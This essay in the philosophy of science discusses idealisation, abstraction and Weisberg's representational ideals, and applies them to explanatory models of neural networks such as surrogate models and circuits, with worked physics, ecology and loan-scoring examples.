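# Idealisation and representational ideals in models of AI systems

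## Models, targets and deliberate falsehood

A scientific model is something that researchers study to learn about something else, called its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA, the equations ecologists use to describe predators and prey, and the picture of a gas as colliding billiard balls. None of these matches its target in every respect. Some of the mismatches are deliberate, and philosophers of science call these idealisations. Philosophers disagree about how a model containing falsehoods can explain anything, and about whether a better model would contain fewer of them. The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence because the largest AI systems have far too many parts for anyone to take in a complete description, so every usable account of how one works leaves things out or gets things wrong.

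The frictionless plane is the usual first example. A physicist modelling a block sliding down a plank imagines that there is no friction, although a real plank would slow the block. The block's acceleration is then g sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. At 30 degrees, the acceleration is about 4.9 metres per second squared. The target is the real, rough plank, and the model is the imagined one, which does not exist.

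Ladyman's *Idealization* reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's observation that a physicist can make the model more accurate by putting a coefficient of friction back in. With a coefficient μ, the acceleration becomes g(sin θ − μ cos θ). For a slippery surface with μ = 0.05 it falls to about 4.5, so the frictionless figure was a little under ten per cent too high. Removing a distortion, or working out what its removal would change, is called de-idealisation. Friction is easy to de-idealise because the physicist knows what is missing, knows how to restore it, and can calculate how much error leaving it out caused.

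An idealisation must also be known to be false. In *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, Mäki (2020) distinguishes idealisations from errors, which people believe, hypotheses, which they put forward for testing, and lies, which they tell to deceive. On lies he disagrees with Cartwright, who wrote the 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. Scientists withdraw an error or a hypothesis once they find it is false, but everybody knew from the start that the plank had friction, so pointing this out is no objection to the model. Mäki compares idealisations with the controls in a laboratory experiment. The theorist sets friction to zero for much the same reason that an experimenter holds a disturbance constant, to see what one factor does without interference from the others.

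### Leaving out and getting wrong

The frictionless model also omits the colour of the block. This seems a different sort of shortcoming from the missing friction, and Martin Jones distinguished the two in a 2005 framework that many philosophers still start from. On his account, to abstract is to say nothing about some feature of the target, which leaves the description incomplete but not false. To idealise is to represent the target as having a feature it lacks.

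The physicist's model of the plank leaves out both colour and friction, but on Jones's account only the omission of friction is a falsehood. The model represents forces, and friction is a force, so leaving it out makes the sum of forces wrong. The model doesn't represent colour at all, so it doesn't misrepresent it. Whether an omission is an abstraction or a falsehood therefore depends on what else the model represents.

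Mäki objects to a different part of the framework, the treatment of an idealisation as a false statement about the world. Economists who assume a closed economy set exports and imports to zero, though none of them believes this is true. They may mean that foreign trade is too small to matter for their purpose, that the model applies only to economies that trade very little, that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version will drop it. Each of these claims could be true. Mäki seems right about what economists intend, and his account is useful because a critic needs to know which claim to attack. But the model still does not match the economy, and this report uses "idealisation" to refer to that mismatch.

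Other critics doubt that omission can be distinguished from falsehood. *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?* by Nicholaos Jones (2008), who is not the Jones of the framework, examines definitions by Steffen Ducheyne. On these definitions, a modeller abstracts from a property by leaving it out, and idealises it by also replacing it with a property that the target lacks. Suppose an object is at 300 kelvin and a model of it includes no temperature. If leaving out "300 kelvin" automatically adds "not 300 kelvin" to the model, then the model contains a property that the object lacks, and by the same reasoning every abstraction is an idealisation. The distinction therefore holds only if omitting a property does not add its negation. This is a modest requirement, because a model with no temperature is not a model of something at the wrong temperature, and on some metaphysical accounts, such as David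 Armstrong's, there are no negative properties to add.

A more serious problem comes from scientific practice. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, describes the maps of the Atlantic floor that the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s from sonar soundings. Tharp left out the water, so she had to decide what the mountains would look like without it, and she shaded them as if the sun shone on the seabed. She also stretched the vertical scale by a factor of forty, because otherwise the Mid-Atlantic Ridge would have looked almost flat. Where no ship had taken soundings, she and her colleagues extended the trends from nearby. Sánchez-Dorado concludes that Tharp's omissions and distortions can hardly be separated, and that Tharp could not have known beforehand which features were irrelevant, because she was drawing the map to find the pattern.

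Sánchez-Dorado reports two further arguments that are more general. Collin Rice holds that omitting some features will almost always distort others. For example, a model of how an organism develops that leaves out the environment misrepresents what the genes contribute. Leif Hancox-Li holds that no general test separates abstractions from idealisations unless the modeller decides in advance to count harmless omissions as abstractions and harmful ones as idealisations, and which omissions are harmless varies with the purpose.

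Tharp's map alone proves less than this, because one can still identify the missing water as an omission and the fortyfold stretch as a distortion, even though leaving out the water encouraged the shading. Rice's argument is harder to answer. When causes interact, omitting one changes what the model implies about the others, so a modeller can build a misleading model without deliberately saying anything false. Sánchez-Dorado leaves open whether to give up the two terms. They seem worth keeping, but nobody can establish that an omission is harmless by examining it alone.

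Some philosophers treat abstraction as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. In *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, Stuart and Kozlov (2024) report Arnon Levy's proposal that one representation is more abstract than another when it is less informative about the same target. For example, "mammal" is more abstract than "Red-tailed Chipmunk". On this view every description is abstract to some degree, since any description could include more detail.

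### Approximation

Approximation is a third way to depart from the target, and scientists often use the word interchangeably with idealisation. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes the two by whether they introduce a new system. He uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the target itself, and "idealisation" for a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly.

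His example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium that resists it slightly. Its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where k measures the resistance, and if it starts from rest the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term describes the early part of the fall almost exactly. Someone who writes v = gt to say roughly how fast the body falls is approximating. Idealising involves imagining a second body falling in a vacuum, for which the same formula is exactly true, and using it as a stand-in to reason about the real fall.

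Discarding a stand-in system always leaves an approximate description of the target, but not every approximation has a stand-in that it describes exactly. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with an exponential law. The law almost never yields a whole number of bacteria, but it is a good approximation because the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. It has no matching ideal system, since for an infinite colony the law reduces to infinity equals infinity.

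A stand-in may also exist but have the wrong properties. Norton stretches a sphere of radius one along one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoids themselves approach an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. A geometer who used the cylinder as a stand-in for a very long ellipsoid would therefore get the ratio wrong by about fifteen per cent, and further stretching would not help. Had the geometer instead lengthened the sphere by inserting a straight tube between its two halves, the ratio would have approached 2, which is the infinite cylinder's ratio.

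Norton's usage is compatible with Martin Jones's, because a physicist who lets a frictionless plank stand for a real one deliberately misrepresents the real one. Norton adds that, before relying on any extreme case, one should check whether the extreme system exists and whether it has the property that the real systems approach.

### Neural networks as targets

The AI systems discussed here are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all of the prominent ones are neural networks, which are programs that turn one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. The input numbers, which may encode a photograph or a sentence, go to a layer of units. That layer's results go to the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives the output.

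Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number, called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result, which the unit passes on, is called its activation. A common rule is to replace negative sums with zero. With weights 0.5 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −2.5 and the activation is zero. Weights stay fixed once training is over, while activations change with every input.

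Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process on more examples, often covering billions or trillions of words for a system that learns to predict text.

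The people who build such a network can print out every weight and compute the output for any given input by running the network, but the printout does not explain why the network behaves as it does. This is partly because large networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. A single weight also has no meaning of its own. Its contribution depends on the other weights and on the input, and when a unit outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect. Many different sets of weights also produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, rearranges thousands of numbers but leaves every output unchanged. Finally, training adjusts the weights only to reduce error, so the network's intermediate steps need not correspond to anything that people have a word for.

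Omission is awkward here in the way Rice describes. A researcher who wants to study part of a network without the rest has to choose numbers to replace the missing part's output. The researcher can use zero or an average, but the intact network might never produce either value at that point.

The word "model" can also mislead. Engineers call the network itself a model, as in "language model", with some justification, since a network trained on medical photographs can represent something in the world. An account of how that network produces its outputs is also a model, and its target is the network.

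Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses a case in which both kinds appear. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, reportedly better than dermatologists do. The network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so they had to shrink and distort the original photographs to fit. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech have suggested that such processing makes the data less similar to real moles and so can undermine the network as a representation of them. Sullivan replies that representation does not require similarity. She adopts James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target when a user with the right key can draw true conclusions from it. For example, a viewer who knows that the colours in a photograph of Barack Obama are inverted can draw the same conclusions about him as from the ordinary print.

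Sullivan thinks the key for a neural network will probably need two parts. An interpretability method, a technique for explaining a network's decisions, has to translate the weights into features that a person can understand. Something else has to connect those features with melanoma in real skin. These two translations raise the questions of how a trained network represents the world and how a second model represents the network.

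The answers can differ. Suppose that a network identified melanomas by the ruler that doctors sometimes lay beside a suspicious mole. An explanation that reported this would be an excellent model of the network, even though it would reveal little about cancer. From here on, the question is how a second model represents the network, and "model" means that second model unless it is part of a name.

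Sullivan is mostly interested in what scientists can learn about the world from networks, but she notes that interpretability methods are themselves idealised models and can therefore fail as idealisations. Some, for instance, replace a network's behaviour near one decision with a straight-line approximation. She proposes that when opaque networks fail to give understanding, the cause is a failed idealisation rather than a lack of similarity to their targets. How informative this proposal is depends on an account of what makes an idealisation fail, which she leaves to later work. The missing account matters at least as much for models of networks. If any sufficiently ingenious key may link an explanation to a network, a great many explanations will pass, and a further standard is needed to determine which features a model must include and how closely it must match the network.

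Researchers have built several kinds of model of learned systems. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that they fit to a network's inputs and outputs to explain the network. A circuit is a small set of the network's components that they claim carries out one behaviour. Solvable limits are extreme cases, such as layers of infinite width, in which theorists can work out exactly what training does. Norton's check plainly applies to these. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's error to its size, its data and the computation used in training, without describing what happens inside the network. People also describe a system as an agent with goals or a character with a temperament, as when someone predicts that a chess program will protect its king because it wants to win. Models of this kind do not include the system's weights.

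## Representational ideals: what to include and how closely to match

By 2007, philosophers had been proposing accounts of idealisation for about thirty years, with little sign of agreement. Michael Weisberg argued in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) that scientists idealise in several ways and with different goals, which would explain why no single account fitted. He calls these goals representational ideals, and they govern how scientists build and judge models. Sullivan blamed failed idealisations without explaining what makes one fail, and representational ideals offer one way to explain this.

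A representational ideal consists of inclusion rules, which determine which features of the target the model must contain, and fidelity rules, which determine how precisely and accurately the model must match the target. For the block sliding down the plank, a physicist might require the model to contain every force on the block and to give its acceleration to within ten per cent. The frictionless model's error is just under ten per cent, so it satisfies the fidelity rule, but it breaks the inclusion rule because it omits friction. A physicist who cares only about the acceleration, and only to within ten per cent, can leave friction out, but one who needs the acceleration to within one per cent has to include friction.

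Weisberg distinguishes two kinds of fidelity in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). Dynamic fidelity is how closely the model's output matches what the target does, and representational fidelity is how well the model's internal structure maps onto the target's.

A model can do well on one and badly on the other, as two forest models show. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes attempts to explain the beech forest that covered much of central Europe before people settled there in large numbers. Most of it was closed canopy, with patches of trees of other species and ages. Wissel's model divides the forest into a grid of squares, each of which passes from open ground to pioneers such as birch, then to mixed woodland, then to mature beech. When an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north is exposed to strong sun, which beech trunks cannot tolerate, and is likely to die too. Patches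 soon form, even from a random starting arrangement. A later model by Rademacher and colleagues, called BEFORE, adds four layers of height and storms that bring down the tallest trees. It also produces patches, but its storms make neighbouring squares develop in step, which Wissel's model could not have predicted because it has no storms.

If the only requirement is that a model produce a patchy forest, both models meet it. We cannot tell from a map of the patches whether real patches arose in the way that either model describes. Weisberg reports that ecologists judged BEFORE to be an improvement, but he thinks it misleading to call it the more accurate of the two. The Wissel model merely omits height, as the frictionless model omits the colour of the block.

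### Five ideals

Weisberg's first ideal, COMPLETENESS, requires a model to include every property of the target, along with anything outside the target that gives rise to those properties. Its fidelity rule requires every part of the model's structure and output to be as precise and accurate as possible. A complete model of the sliding block would have to include the grain of the wood and the draught from the window.

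Under the simplicity ideal (SIMPLICITY), the modeller includes as little as possible. The fidelity rule requires only a qualitative match between the model's behaviour and the target's. For example, a forest model must produce patches, and a model of a block sliding down a plank must make the block go faster when the plank is steeper, but the numbers need not agree. The modeller also doesn't have to show that the parts of the model correspond to anything that causes the behaviour.

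The primary-cause ideal (1-CAUSAL) is stricter than the simplicity ideal about mechanisms. The modeller includes only the main causal factors that produce the behaviour in the target. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg says he would assess such a model by checking that every mechanism in it is also in the target and that it reproduces the main behaviour of interest. The target may contain any number of further mechanisms without counting against the model. For example, a model that produces patches in a forest through falling sunlight-damaged trees would not meet this ideal if storms turned out to be responsible, although the simplicity ideal would allow any rule that produced the patches.

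The output ideal (MAXOUT) places no restriction on what goes into the model. Its fidelity rule requires the model's predictions to be as precise and accurate as possible but sets no requirement for the model's structure. By this standard, an exact copy of a neural network is a perfect model of the network, even if the person using it understands neither the copy nor the original.

The last ideal is generality over possible targets (P-GENERAL). The modeller includes whatever lets the model apply to the largest number of possible systems and leaves out whatever ties it to particular ones. Elliott-Graves's *What are General Models About?* uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to explain how this differs from generality over actual targets. Schelling placed two groups of agents on a checkerboard and let each agent move if too few of its neighbours belonged to its own group. The board divides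 into separate neighbourhoods even when agents want only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like them. Schelling did not base the board on any city, and Elliott-Graves doubts that it applies to many real ones. But the result holds when the agents' preferences, the neighbourhood size or the order of moves changes, so the model covers a great many possible cities.

A modeller who aims for generality has to choose a standard of fidelity before counting the systems that a model covers. Elliott-Graves's example is the exponential law of population growth. The law applies loosely to every population, because every population has a growth rate, but it applies well only to bacteria in a laboratory before they begin to run short of resources. A modeller can therefore easily make a model more general by relaxing the standard of fidelity, so a claim of generality is not very informative unless the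 modeller states how close the match must be.

### Ranking models and choosing what to do next

Weisberg thinks the completeness ideal is useful even though nobody could write down a complete model of a plank, because scientists can use an ideal without ever reaching it. They can use it to rank imperfect models. By the completeness ideal, a model of the block that includes friction is better than one that leaves it out. They can also use it to decide what to work on. A physicist committed to completeness who has dealt with friction will turn to air resistance, then perhaps to the slight bending of the plank, and will always have more to add. A physicist who holds the primary-cause ideal, and who wants to know why blocks slide faster down steeper planks, can stop at gravity and the angle.

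Ranking is harder when each model has something the other lacks. Suppose that one model of the block includes gravity and friction, and another includes gravity and air resistance. Weisberg's later work offers a way to score them. The modeller lists the relevant features of model and target, gives each a weight, and computes

score = weight of shared features / (weight of shared features + weight of unshared features).

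The score is 1 if model and target share everything on the list and 0 if they share nothing. Each model shares two of the three forces with the target, so it scores about 0.67 if the forces have equal weight. If the block carries a sail, we might give air resistance a weight of 3 and the other two forces a weight of 1 each. The model with friction then scores 2/5, or 0.4, and the model with air resistance scores 4/5, or 0.8.

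The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the judgement goes into choosing the weights. Donal Khosrowi describes similarity on Weisberg's account as a relation between a model, a target and a modeller, because it depends partly on the modeller's goals. An established theory sometimes helps, as fluid mechanics does for models of the atmosphere, but Weisberg concedes that biologists and social scientists often have no such theory. Rademacher and colleagues wanted to give most weight to the mechanisms that cause patchiness, but they did not know which mechanisms those were and built BEFORE partly to find out. In such a case, modellers can use the ideal to guide their research before they can use it to rank the results.

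### Three kinds of idealisation

Weisberg uses the ideals to sort idealisation into three kinds. In Galilean idealisation, scientists distort the target because they cannot yet do the calculation otherwise. Weisberg takes this account from Ernan McMullin and names the practice after Galileo, who wanted to study falling bodies without air resistance but had to settle for the least resistance he could find. In minimalist idealisation, which Weisberg bases on work by Michael Strevens among others, scientists keep only the core causal factors. For example, a standard derivation of Boyle's law falsely assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another, but at low pressure the collisions do not change what the law predicts. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists build several models that contradict one another. The United States National Weather Service, for example, combines three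 forecasting models because it has found that the combination predicts better than any one of them. Richard Levins gave the general argument for this practice, which is that the qualities modellers want from a model often trade off against each other.

| Kind of idealisation | Ideal behind it | What becomes of the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Galilean | Completeness | Scientists remove them as mathematics and computers improve |
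| Minimalist | Primary-cause | They stay, because removing them would only add irrelevant detail |
| Multiple-models | No single ideal; each model may serve a different one, such as simplicity, output or generality | Some stay, because nobody expects a single best model |

A model's equations do not determine which row it belongs in. The formula g sin θ for the frictionless plank could belong in any of them. A physicist who plans to add friction later is making a Galilean idealisation. Another might use the formula to explain why a heavy block and a light one slide equally fast. Ordinary friction does not change that fact, so this physicist has no reason ever to include it. A third might keep the formula for quick estimates and use a detailed simulation for design work.

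A critic who points out the missing friction tells the first physicist nothing new. To challenge the second physicist, the critic has to show that friction changes the comparison between heavy and light blocks. The same applies to a critic who lists the parts of a neural network that a simplified account omits.

### What counts as making a difference

A small invented example makes it possible to check the effect of a fidelity rule exactly. Suppose that a bank has trained a system to score loan applications from three yes/no facts. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise, let b do the same for savings, and let c do the same for a landline telephone. After training, the score is

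3a + b + 0.2c + ab,

and the bank accepts anyone who scores 3 or more. The last term gives an extra point to applicants who have both income and savings.

Suppose a researcher models the scorer by the primary-cause ideal, which includes only the factors that make a difference. If the behaviour to explain is the bank's decision, the rule "accept if a" predicts it perfectly. Applicants with a steady income score at least 3 and applicants without one score at most 1.2, regardless of whether they have savings or a telephone. So b and c make no difference to the decision, and under this ideal the researcher must leave them out.

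If the model must give the score itself to within 0.5, it has to include savings (b). Among applicants with an income and no telephone, those without savings score 3 and those with savings score 5. A model that ignores savings has to give both groups the same number, and even the best choice, 4, is wrong by 1 for each group. The model can still leave out the telephone (c), because 3a + b + ab is never wrong by more than 0.2. If the score must be exact, the model has to include c as well.

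The scorer works the same way in all three cases. Only the fidelity rule has changed, and the list of difference-makers has changed with it. The inclusion rule of the primary-cause ideal therefore does not determine what to include until the researcher specifies how finely to describe the behaviour. Once the behaviour and the tolerance are fixed, whether savings make a difference is a matter of fact that anyone can check. But two researchers who disagree about whether some part of a network matters may just have chosen different tolerances.

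Suppose next that the researcher cannot see the formula, and fits a surrogate model to the scorer's inputs and outputs. The researcher chooses an additive model, in which each fact contributes a fixed number of points, and arrives at

3.5a + 1.5b + 0.2c − 0.25.

For applicants without a telephone, the two sets of scores are as follows. A telephone adds 0.2 to both.

| Steady income (a) | Savings (b) | Scorer | Additive model |
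|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.25 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 3.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.75 |

The additive model gets every decision right and every score to within 0.25, and no additive model could have a smaller maximum error. In the scorer, savings add one more point for applicants with an income than for applicants without, whereas in an additive model savings must add the same amount for both groups. This one-point difference is calculated from four scores, so the sizes of the additive model's errors on those four must total at least one point, and the largest must be at least 0.25.

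Yet the model is wrong about how the scorer treats savings. In the model, savings add 1.5 points for everyone, but in the scorer they add 1 point for applicants without an income and 2 for those with one. An applicant who used the model to estimate how much savings would raise their score would be off by half a point, twice the largest error in any score. The model's perfect record on decisions also depends on where the threshold happens to be. Raising it to 4.8 would expose the mistake, because the scorer would still accept an applicant with income, savings and no telephone, while the additive model would give that applicant 4.75 and predict a rejection.

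A stricter fidelity rule for the output would have caught this, since any tolerance below 0.25 excludes every additive model. Output tests can rule out structures in practice too. Weisberg cites a study, reported by Grimm and colleagues, of nomadic herdsmen in north Cameroon who negotiate with farmers for pasture. Real herdsmen keep a network of relationships across many villages. A model in which they weigh only costs did not reproduce this network, but one in which they also remember past agreements and refusals did. This is good evidence against the first model but weaker evidence for the second, because another way of reasoning might produce the same network.

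A model can match a system's outputs perfectly and still have a different internal structure. There are only eight possible applicants, so a programmer could replace the scorer's formula with a list of eight stored scores. The list and the formula would give exactly the same score for every application, and would differ only when someone edited them. Doubling only the points that the formula gives for savings changes the scores of four kinds of applicant, whereas changing one entry in the list changes the score of one. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of editing a network therefore needs a fidelity rule for structure and evidence beyond the network's outputs.

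How much structure the additive model gets right also depends on how the researcher describes that structure. The model and the scorer share the feature "savings raise the score", but not the feature "savings raise the score by more for people with an income". Weisberg lets modellers describe features as coarsely or as finely as they like. This suits the variety of scientific work, but it also lets a researcher make a model match better by describing the target more vaguely. A claim that a model matches a network's structure should therefore come with the list of features compared.

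### Whether there is a fourth kind

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, accept Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation but argue that they omit a common practice in biology. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used to study why animals of the same species often hold back in fights, although an animal that fought all out would seem to win more food and mates. Biologists at the time commonly explained the restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether selection acting on individuals could produce it.

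In the game, a Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove makes a display and retreats if the other attacks. Winning the resource is worth V in reproductive success and an injury costs C, which is larger than V. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning and of injury, so they average (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. If Hawks are a fraction p of the population, the average payoffs are

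Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Hawks and Doves have equal expected payoffs when the proportion of Hawks, p, is V/C, and the population is stable at that proportion. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's fitness (V) and an injury subtracts 8 (C), a quarter of the animals are Hawks and only one encounter in sixteen is between two Hawks, so individual selection can sustain restraint.

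The population in the game is infinite and reproduces asexually. Opponents meet in pairs at random and are equally matched, the payoffs never change, and winning the resource translates perfectly into offspring. Rohwer and Rice argue that these idealisations do not belong to any of Weisberg's kinds. They are not Galilean, because Maynard Smith and Price would have no reason to remove them even with better computers. Maynard Smith and Price meant the game to bear on species that differ in all these details, and adding the details of one species would limit it to that species. The idealisations are not minimalist either, because Maynard Smith and Price were not trying to identify what caused restraint in any real population. Nor are the idealisations a case of multiple models, because one model was enough to answer the question.

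They call this practice hypothetical pattern idealisation. They say such a model is explanatory without being an explanation. It gives people true beliefs that are relevant to why animals show restraint, such as the belief that individual selection is compatible with restraint, but it does not represent how restraint arose anywhere.

A defender of Weisberg might reply that the game does isolate a real cause, natural selection, at a general level. Rohwer and Rice answer that the species concerned are too varied to share one set of core causes, and that no real population undergoes the type of selection in the game. Their answer is persuasive about what Maynard Smith and Price set out to do, but less so about why the model is worth having. The result depends on injuries reducing an animal's fitness by more than the prize would increase it. If that were never true of real animals, the game would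 do little to make their restraint less puzzling. Rohwer and Rice accept that an explanatory model needs some connection with the world, but hold that this connection varies from case to case, so it is hard to say when a hypothetical model has too little.

Their argument against multiple models is the weakest of the three. One game is enough to show that restraint could evolve in one imaginary population, but they also want it to show that restraint could evolve in a wide range of populations, and a single infinite, asexual population is weak evidence for that. Schelling's checkerboard, their example from economics, has wider support because other researchers varied the preferences, the layout and the rules and still found segregation. Those variations are not quite multiple-models idealisation in Weisberg's sense, since they need not be rival accounts of any real city, but the claim that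 segregation arises under a wide range of conditions still depends on having many models.

The objection also challenges the three kinds of idealisation more than the five ideals. One of those ideals, generality over possible targets, already describes much of what Maynard Smith and Price wanted. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* goes further and sets a separate standard for models that show how something could happen. That standard counts only whether the model reproduces the target's properties, not whether it does so by the target's mechanisms. Rohwer and Rice say that Weisberg never claimed his list was exhaustive, and that they want to extend it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's review *Idealization* (2014), published a year later, still counted three kinds. It seems reasonable to add a fourth kind to the classification and keep the inclusion and fidelity rules as they are.

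A fidelity rule needs something for the model to match, but Rohwer and Rice say that a hypothetical model need not have a target system at all. Elliott-Graves offers a possible solution by allowing generic targets, such as segregation in general rather than segregation in Chicago. The checkerboard model can match a generic target in its output, because separate neighbourhoods appear, without matching the structure of any particular city. She warns that people then move from claims about how something could happen to claims about how it did. The same risk arises when a researcher trains a very small network and some behaviour emerges. The result shows that training can produce the behaviour, but the researcher still has to look inside a larger network to find out whether the behaviour arose there in the same way.

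## The case for completeness

Defenders of the completeness ideal claim that a modeller who omits or deliberately distorts a detail still needs to get it right eventually, even if that takes decades. They do not expect anyone to reach the ideal. Ernan McMullin, whose account of Galilean idealisation Weisberg adopted, gave the classic version of their argument in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). When removing a distortion improves a model's predictions, McMullin takes this as evidence that the model was on the right track.

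One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr pictured an electron orbiting a nucleus that never moves, as though the nucleus were infinitely heavy. From measured quantities such as the electron's mass and charge, he calculated the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off, and got it right to three figures. The same model implies that the constant for helium with one electron removed is exactly four times hydrogen's. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied by letting the nucleus move, which divides each constant by 1 + m/M, where m is the electron's mass and M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times as heavy, so the ratio becomes

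4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016.

Bohr did not choose these masses to fit Fowler's measurement. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, quotes McMullin's reasoning that if a model merely reproduced the known data, there would be no reason to expect that replacing a false assumption with a truer one would improve it. The correction works because a hydrogen atom really has a light part and a heavy part that attract each other.

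McMullin also counts leaving something unspecified for the time being as idealisation. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, gives McMullin's example of Rutherford's atom, the forerunner of Bohr's. The nucleus in Bohr's model has a mass and a charge but no parts, and physicists worked out what is inside a proton only much later. McMullin holds that a model that can absorb such additions for years probably resembles its target.

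Bakshi calls one of McMullin's inferences from successful correction to real structure "a cheap way out", and the later history of Bohr's model gives some reason to agree. Arnold Sommerfeld added the effects of relativity to the orbits, and the extended model predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which what looks like a single line is several lines very close together. By McMullin's reasoning, this success was further evidence that the orbits were real, but electrons do not travel in orbits. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, report that physicists abandoned the model largely because other discrepancies remained after every correction.

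The successful corrections were good evidence for some parts of the model, such as the masses and the energy levels, and poor evidence for the rest. Saatsi suggests separating the two by checking whether a prediction survives when the false assumption varies. Changing the nucleus's mass from infinity to its real value changes hydrogen's Rydberg constant by only about one part in 1,800, so the model's success did not depend on the infinite mass.

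Even people who intend to leave a detail out for good have a reason to want it studied. A physicist might use a frictionless plank to explain why a heavy block and a light one slide equally fast. To know that friction doesn't affect the comparison, somebody has to include it in a calculation or an experiment. The acceleration with friction is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), which doesn't depend on the block's mass because gravity and friction are both proportional to it. Air resistance would affect the comparison. It depends on the block's shape and speed but not on its mass, so it slows a light block more than a heavy one of the same shape. Friction and air resistance look equally negligible until someone does the calculation. This seems to me the best argument for completeness, because even a very sparse model relies on somebody having studied what it omits.

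### All the relevant detail

Philosophers of biology have also disagreed about detail in mechanistic explanations. These explanations account for what a system does by describing its parts, what the parts do and how they fit together. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse that gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but they did not specify the molecules that do this. Carl Craver called their model a "mechanism sketch" for this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts. Critics including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and Arnon Levy took him to be committed to the view that adding detail always improves an explanation, and objected that leaving detail out is often harmless and sometimes helps.

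Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on a contrast. Kohar (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, illustrates this with a car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour. An explanation of why it is going at 90 rather than 88 may cite different parts of the car from an explanation of why it is going at 90 rather than standing still. Craver and Kaplan say that a description is complete when it contains all and only the factors relevant to the chosen contrast. They call this Salmon-completeness, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If two models differ only in how many of these relevant details they include, the one with more explains better.

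According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, a model that explains how a mechanism works must reveal at least something about the parts between input and output. A list of a loan scorer's eight possible scores would not meet this requirement, although it predicts every score exactly.

Restricting completeness to relevant detail removes much of the disagreement with minimalists. Michael Strevens, one of the sources for Weisberg's minimalist idealisation, leaves out of an explanation every causal influence that makes no difference to whether the event occurs. Craver and Kaplan would leave out the same influences. To explain why the loan scorer accepted an applicant rather than refusing them, both sides would mention income and leave out savings and the telephone. Both would mention savings if asked why the applicant scored 5 rather than 3.

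The two sides still disagree about details that both accept have some causal influence. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains the nerve impulse less well than a model that also covers the molecules, even if nobody needs the longer version. In correspondence reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good reasons to leave things out. But a minimalist can say that the shorter version is no worse as an explanation, because the molecules affect the impulse only through the rates at which channels open and close, and the equations already contain those rates. Restricting explanations to relevant detail cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether such details are relevant.

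Kohar has a different objection. A speed of 90 can be compared with any number of other speeds, so if every contrast has its own mechanism, the car contains an unlimited number of mechanisms. Scientists also use one model to answer many such questions. He proposes a single description of the mechanism, which can be more or less complete, and separate explanations that take from it what a particular question requires. This seems right, and it makes completeness a more reasonable goal, because nobody has to keep the whole description in mind to answer one question.

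### A complete model that explains nothing

Scientists cannot completely describe most of the things they study, but anyone with a neural network's weights file can copy the network in minutes or hours. The copy has the same weights and, on the same hardware and software, produces the same activations and outputs. It omits only the history of the network's training, which Weisberg's completeness ideal also requires, but it explains no more than the original does.

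The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945) that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. A second cat is useful because a physiologist can experiment on it. A copied network is even better for experiments because a researcher can change one weight, run the network, then restore the weight and start again. But the researcher still has to work out what the results mean.

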